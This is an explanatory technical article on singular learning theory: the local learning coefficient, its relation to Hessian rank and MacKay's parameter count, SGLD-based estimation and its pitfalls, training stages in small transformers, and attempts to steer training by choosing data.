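Curvature-based counts assign zero to a direction in which the loss has no curvature. This is correct if the loss is constant along that direction, but a loss can have zero curvature at its minimum and still rise on either side. For example, the losses $w^2$ and $w^4$, each from a model with one parameter $w$, are both lowest at $w=0$, where their second derivatives are 2 and 0. MacKay's count for $w^4$ is therefore zero at every positive $z$, as if the loss did not depend on $w$, even though the data do constrain $w$. With $n$ examples one can detect a rise of roughly $1/n$ in the average loss, so 10,000 examples confine $w$ to within about 0.01 of zero in the first model and about 0.1 in the second.

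### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures complexity without a quadratic approximation. A model is singular if different parameter settings give the same predictions, or if its Fisher matrix has zero eigenvalues somewhere. Neural networks are singular on both grounds. Building on this theory, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a number $\lambda$ for a single minimum. (Earlier sections used $\lambda$ for eigenvalues. Here $h$ stands for a curvature of the average loss.)

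Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For the loss $w^2$, these settings run from $-\sqrt\varepsilon$ to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $V = 2\varepsilon^{1/2}$. For $w^4$, the volume is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$. The exponent of $\varepsilon$ is the local learning coefficient, so it is 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$.

| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Width for $w^2$ | Width for $w^4$ |
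|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

In general the volume follows

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ is a constant and the whole number $m$ is 1 in both examples. When $m=1$, halving the tolerance takes $\lambda$ more bits of information about the parameters.

If the loss is a sum of terms that depend on different parameters, their exponents add. Each quadratic direction contributes 1/2, each quartic one 1/4, and each flat one nothing. A model with $d$ quadratic directions has $\lambda = d/2$, so $2\lambda$ is the natural count of directions, and a quartic direction counts as half a parameter. The steepness affects only $c$. The losses $100w^2$ and $0.0001w^2$ both have $\lambda = 1/2$, and for the running example, with curvatures from 100 down to 0.01, $2\lambda$ is 5. This insensitivity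 to steepness is a drawback for real networks, whose many tiny positive curvatures would each count as a full parameter.

In the toy model $f = abx$ with a true slope of zero, the loss is $\tfrac12a^2b^2$, and every entry of the Hessian at $(0,0)$ is zero. The local learning coefficient there is $\lambda = 1/2$, with multiplicity $m=2$. This gives $2\lambda = 1$, which is sensible for a model that can express only a slope.

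The Bayesian reason for treating $2\lambda$ as a dimension comes from the evidence, which MacKay's rule for weight decay maximises. Near a minimum, minus its logarithm is approximately

$$nL + \lambda\log n$$

If the data determine all of a model's parameters, the second term is $\tfrac d2\log n$, so $2\lambda$ takes the place of the parameter count. The formula also predicts when the Bayesian posterior will favour a more complex solution. If one solution has a loss 0.001 lower than another's and a $\lambda$ 10 higher, the posterior favours the simpler one up to about 117,000 examples and the more accurate one after that.

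Smooth changes of coordinates do not change $\lambda$. Lau and colleagues prove this by showing that a smooth change with a smooth inverse multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, which can alter $c$ but not the exponent. With a true slope of 1, $\lambda$ is 1/2 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$, the two settings whose curvatures differed fiftyfold in the rescaling example.

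The guarantee does not cover a change that is smooth in only one direction. Lau and colleagues construct a model that blends two functions,

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8)f_2(x)$$

where $f_1$ is the identity and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The simple function, at $w=1$, has $\lambda = 1/2$, and the lookup table, at $w=0$, has only 1/16. Writing $u=w^8$ gives the same family of functions and raises the second value to 1/2. The coefficient therefore measures how hard a solution is for one particular model to specify, which need not match how complicated the function is.

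### A ceiling on the Hessian rank

In November 2026, Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved that at any local minimum of the expected loss $R$,

$$\operatorname{rank}\nabla^2R \le 2\lambda$$

provided that the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Their proof changes coordinates so that the loss becomes $\lVert u\rVert^2 + \text{Res}(v)$, with one coordinate in $u$ for each unit of rank and only higher-order terms in the remainder. The $u$ part alone gives $\lambda = r/2$, where $r$ is the rank. Because the remainder is never negative, adding it can only shrink the low-loss region faster. MacKay's count never exceeds the rank, so $2\lambda$ is a ceiling on that too.

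One of their examples multiplies 3 inputs by a $2\times3$ matrix $V$ and the result by a $10\times2$ matrix $U$. The target is a matrix of rank 1. Three settings of the 26 weights reproduce it exactly:

| Weights | Hessian rank | $2\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| $U$ of rank 2, $V$ of rank 1 | 14 | 14 |
| $U$ of rank 1, $V$ of rank 2 | 21 | 21 |
| both of rank 1 | 12 | 14 |

The last row of the table includes higher-order directions that the Hessian misses. The table also shows a limit of invariance. All three settings compute the same function, but $2\lambda$ can be 14 or 21 because no smooth change of coordinates that preserves the loss takes the second setting to either of the others.

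The other theorem concerns the covering number, the smallest number of loss functions needed so that every model near a global minimum lies within a distance $\tau$ of one of them. For models within parameter distance $\delta$ of the minimum, it is at most

$$\left(1+\frac{2L}{\tau-C\delta^2}\right)^{2\lambda}$$

for constants $L$ and $C$. The theorem needs an analytic loss and a model that can reach the lowest loss any function could achieve. It also needs the covariance of the single-example gradients to be at most a constant multiple of the Hessian, which holds for the usual log-likelihood losses. The raw parameter count does not appear.

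The bound applies only to distances $\tau$ above $C\delta^2$, a threshold large enough to hide the higher-order directions. Muta and Imaizumi prove it with the Hessian rank as the exponent, then replace the rank with the larger $2\lambda$. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer $\lambda$ to the rank as a predictor of generalisation. Their resulting limit on the generalisation gap contains the term $96\sqrt{2\lambda LB/n}$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss. For a model with 26 weights, with $L=B=1$ and $2\lambda=14$, that term alone stays above 1 until there are about 129,000 examples.

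They also estimated $\lambda$ in small networks trained to output zero. With the smooth activation function GELU, $2\lambda$ was roughly an upper limit on the number of large eigenvalues. With ReLU, whose kink violates the assumption that the function is analytic, the results did not clearly support the inequality.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Exact values are known only for special models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formula for an upper limit, and notes that exact values generally require mathematics specific to each model. For everything else, Lau and colleagues use

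$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

where $L_n$ is the training loss, $w^*$ is the trained setting and $\mathbb E$ averages over random settings near it. To draw these settings, they run stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with three changes: the program multiplies the loss gradient by $n\beta$, adds normal noise of variance $\epsilon$ at every step, and pulls the parameters back towards $w^*$ with strength $\gamma$. Here $\epsilon$ is the sampler's step size. If the pull is negligible, the average of $n\beta L$ is exactly 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$.

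The pull matters for weakly curved directions. On a quadratic loss with curvatures $h_i$, a short calculation gives

$$2\hat\lambda = \sum_i\frac{h_i}{h_i+\gamma/(n\beta)}$$

This is MacKay's count with $z = \gamma/(n\beta)$. Stopping the sampler early has a similar effect, because noise takes a long time to spread along a flat direction. The table applies two published sets of settings to the running example, one from Lau and colleagues' experiments on the image network ResNet18 and the other from the language model in Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

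| Calculation | $2\lambda$ or its estimate |
|---|---|
| Definition | 5 |
| ResNet18 settings, unlimited steps | 4.98 |
| ResNet18 settings, 3,000 steps | about 3.2 |
| Language-model settings, unlimited steps | 1.84 |

Unlike the true coefficient, the estimate depends on the size of a curvature, and estimates are comparable only if they are computed with the same settings.

Lau and colleagues found that training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum lowered $\hat\lambda$ and raised test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero. Those changes also tend to reduce curvature. On a quadratic loss, a direction counts in full after 3,000 steps at these sampler settings only if its curvature is well above 0.4, so part of the fall in $\hat\lambda$ may be due to lower curvature.

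Deep linear networks allow a direct check of the estimates, because Miki Aoyagi has derived their exact coefficients. Lau and colleagues matched these values closely in networks of up to 100 million parameters, after tuning the step size separately for each range of sizes. They recommend keeping the acceptance probability, a standard measure of a sampler's numerical error, between 0.9 and 0.95. They mistakenly advise increasing the step size if the probability is too low, but larger steps cause larger errors. They also discard the first 90% of each run.

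*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested five samplers on linear networks and found plain SGLD fragile. In networks of 10 million parameters, its average error was near zero only at step sizes where a significant fraction of runs broke down numerically. A version that rescales each parameter's step, as the optimiser RMSProp does, worked over a wider range of step sizes. Its failures were also easier to notice in a small language model, where plain SGLD with too large a step could return a plausible but wrong number. No theorem guarantees that these samplers converge on linear networks. The usual proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, but the loss of a linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so its gradient can grow faster when $N > 1$.

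*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) offers a more practical sign that the estimates are meaningful. Across the Pythia language models, $\hat\lambda$ correlated closely, and sometimes linearly, with how far one could compress the network, for example by storing its weights at lower precision.

### Stages in the training of small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ at many checkpoints while training two transformers. One was a language model with two layers and about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the curve of $\hat\lambda$, marked the points where it levelled off as boundaries between stages, and then looked for changes in what the model did:

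| Training steps | What the language model acquired |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it |
| after 17,000 | no significant change found |

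The estimate fell during the third stage, although the model was gaining a new mechanism. Five training runs with different random seeds all showed the first four stages, but in three of them the last stage split further. The stage boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing and the amount of smoothing.

The other transformer had about 50,000 parameters. It read a series of input-output pairs from a random linear rule and had to predict the next output. Again, $\hat\lambda$ divided training into five stages. In the third and fourth, from step 40,000 to step 320,000, $\hat\lambda$ fell while many weights in the normalisation layers went to zero. The trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian did not show three of the four boundaries between stages. From about step 20,000, for instance, they fell while $\hat\lambda$ was still rising.

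This is good evidence against those two statistics, which depend mostly on the steepest directions. It does not show that $\hat\lambda$ is better than MacKay's count, which Hoogland and colleagues did not compute. Because $\hat\lambda$ and MacKay's count agree on a quadratic loss with matching settings, comparing them would show whether the higher-order directions matter.

Also, $\lambda$ is defined at a minimum, and most checkpoints are not at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training if the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough, but they call explaining this an open problem. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows that on a sloping loss with no curvature, the sampler drifts downhill and the estimate is negative. The estimate is $-1$ when $n\beta=100$, the gradient has length 0.1 and the pull keeps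 the noise within about 0.1 in each direction.

An alternative estimator multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by $(n\beta)^2$, so it needs no reference loss. On the same slope it gives $+1$, which doesn't measure curvature either. Mini-batch noise also inflates the estimate. In networks trained on MNIST, Cai evaluated each sampled setting on several batches and found that batch noise made up 77.5% of the variance after 40 passes through the data. With the noise subtracted, the estimate fell in mid-training and then rose again, while the uncorrected variance kept falling.

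### Attempts to steer with the coefficient

No published optimiser appears to use $\hat\lambda$ as a control signal. The evidence in transformers is mostly retrospective, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and nobody has yet used $\hat\lambda$ to predict a transition before it happened.

The closest work, *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), changes the training data. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, using data that fit two rules perfectly: one checks the nesting, and the other only checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets. Among solutions with equal loss, the Bayesian posterior favours the one with the lower $\lambda$. They therefore estimated how much each training example would raise $\lambda$ for each rule, and added examples of the kinds whose effects differed between the rules. They trained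 100 models on each dataset and tested them on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, which only the nesting rule rejects.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the test strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With examples chosen to raise $\lambda$ for nesting | 0.004 |
| With examples chosen to raise $\lambda$ for counting | 0.497 |

Both changes pushed the models in the intended direction, and the first eliminated the nesting rule. But the last dataset lowered $\lambda$ for both rules, and by much more for nesting, instead of raising it for counting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their linear approximation fails for changes this large. The method also relies on the unproven hypothesis that SGD favours the same solutions as a Bayesian posterior.

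*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses related measurements to choose training data for models of percolation, the formation of connected paths through a random grid. The choice of data sped up or slowed down learning, but the paper did not target the coefficient itself.

Wang and Murfet changed the data once, before training, and leave adjustment during training to future work. One obstacle is the computation needed to measure complexity repeatedly. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 GPU-hours to measure the checkpoints of their 3-million-parameter language model, although using fewer sampling runs cut this to about 2 hours on a TPU, Google's AI chip. Lau and colleagues measured ResNet18 every 1,000 training steps. Each measurement used 3,000 sampling steps with batches four times as large as those used in training, so measuring the network meant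 processing 12 times as many images as training it.
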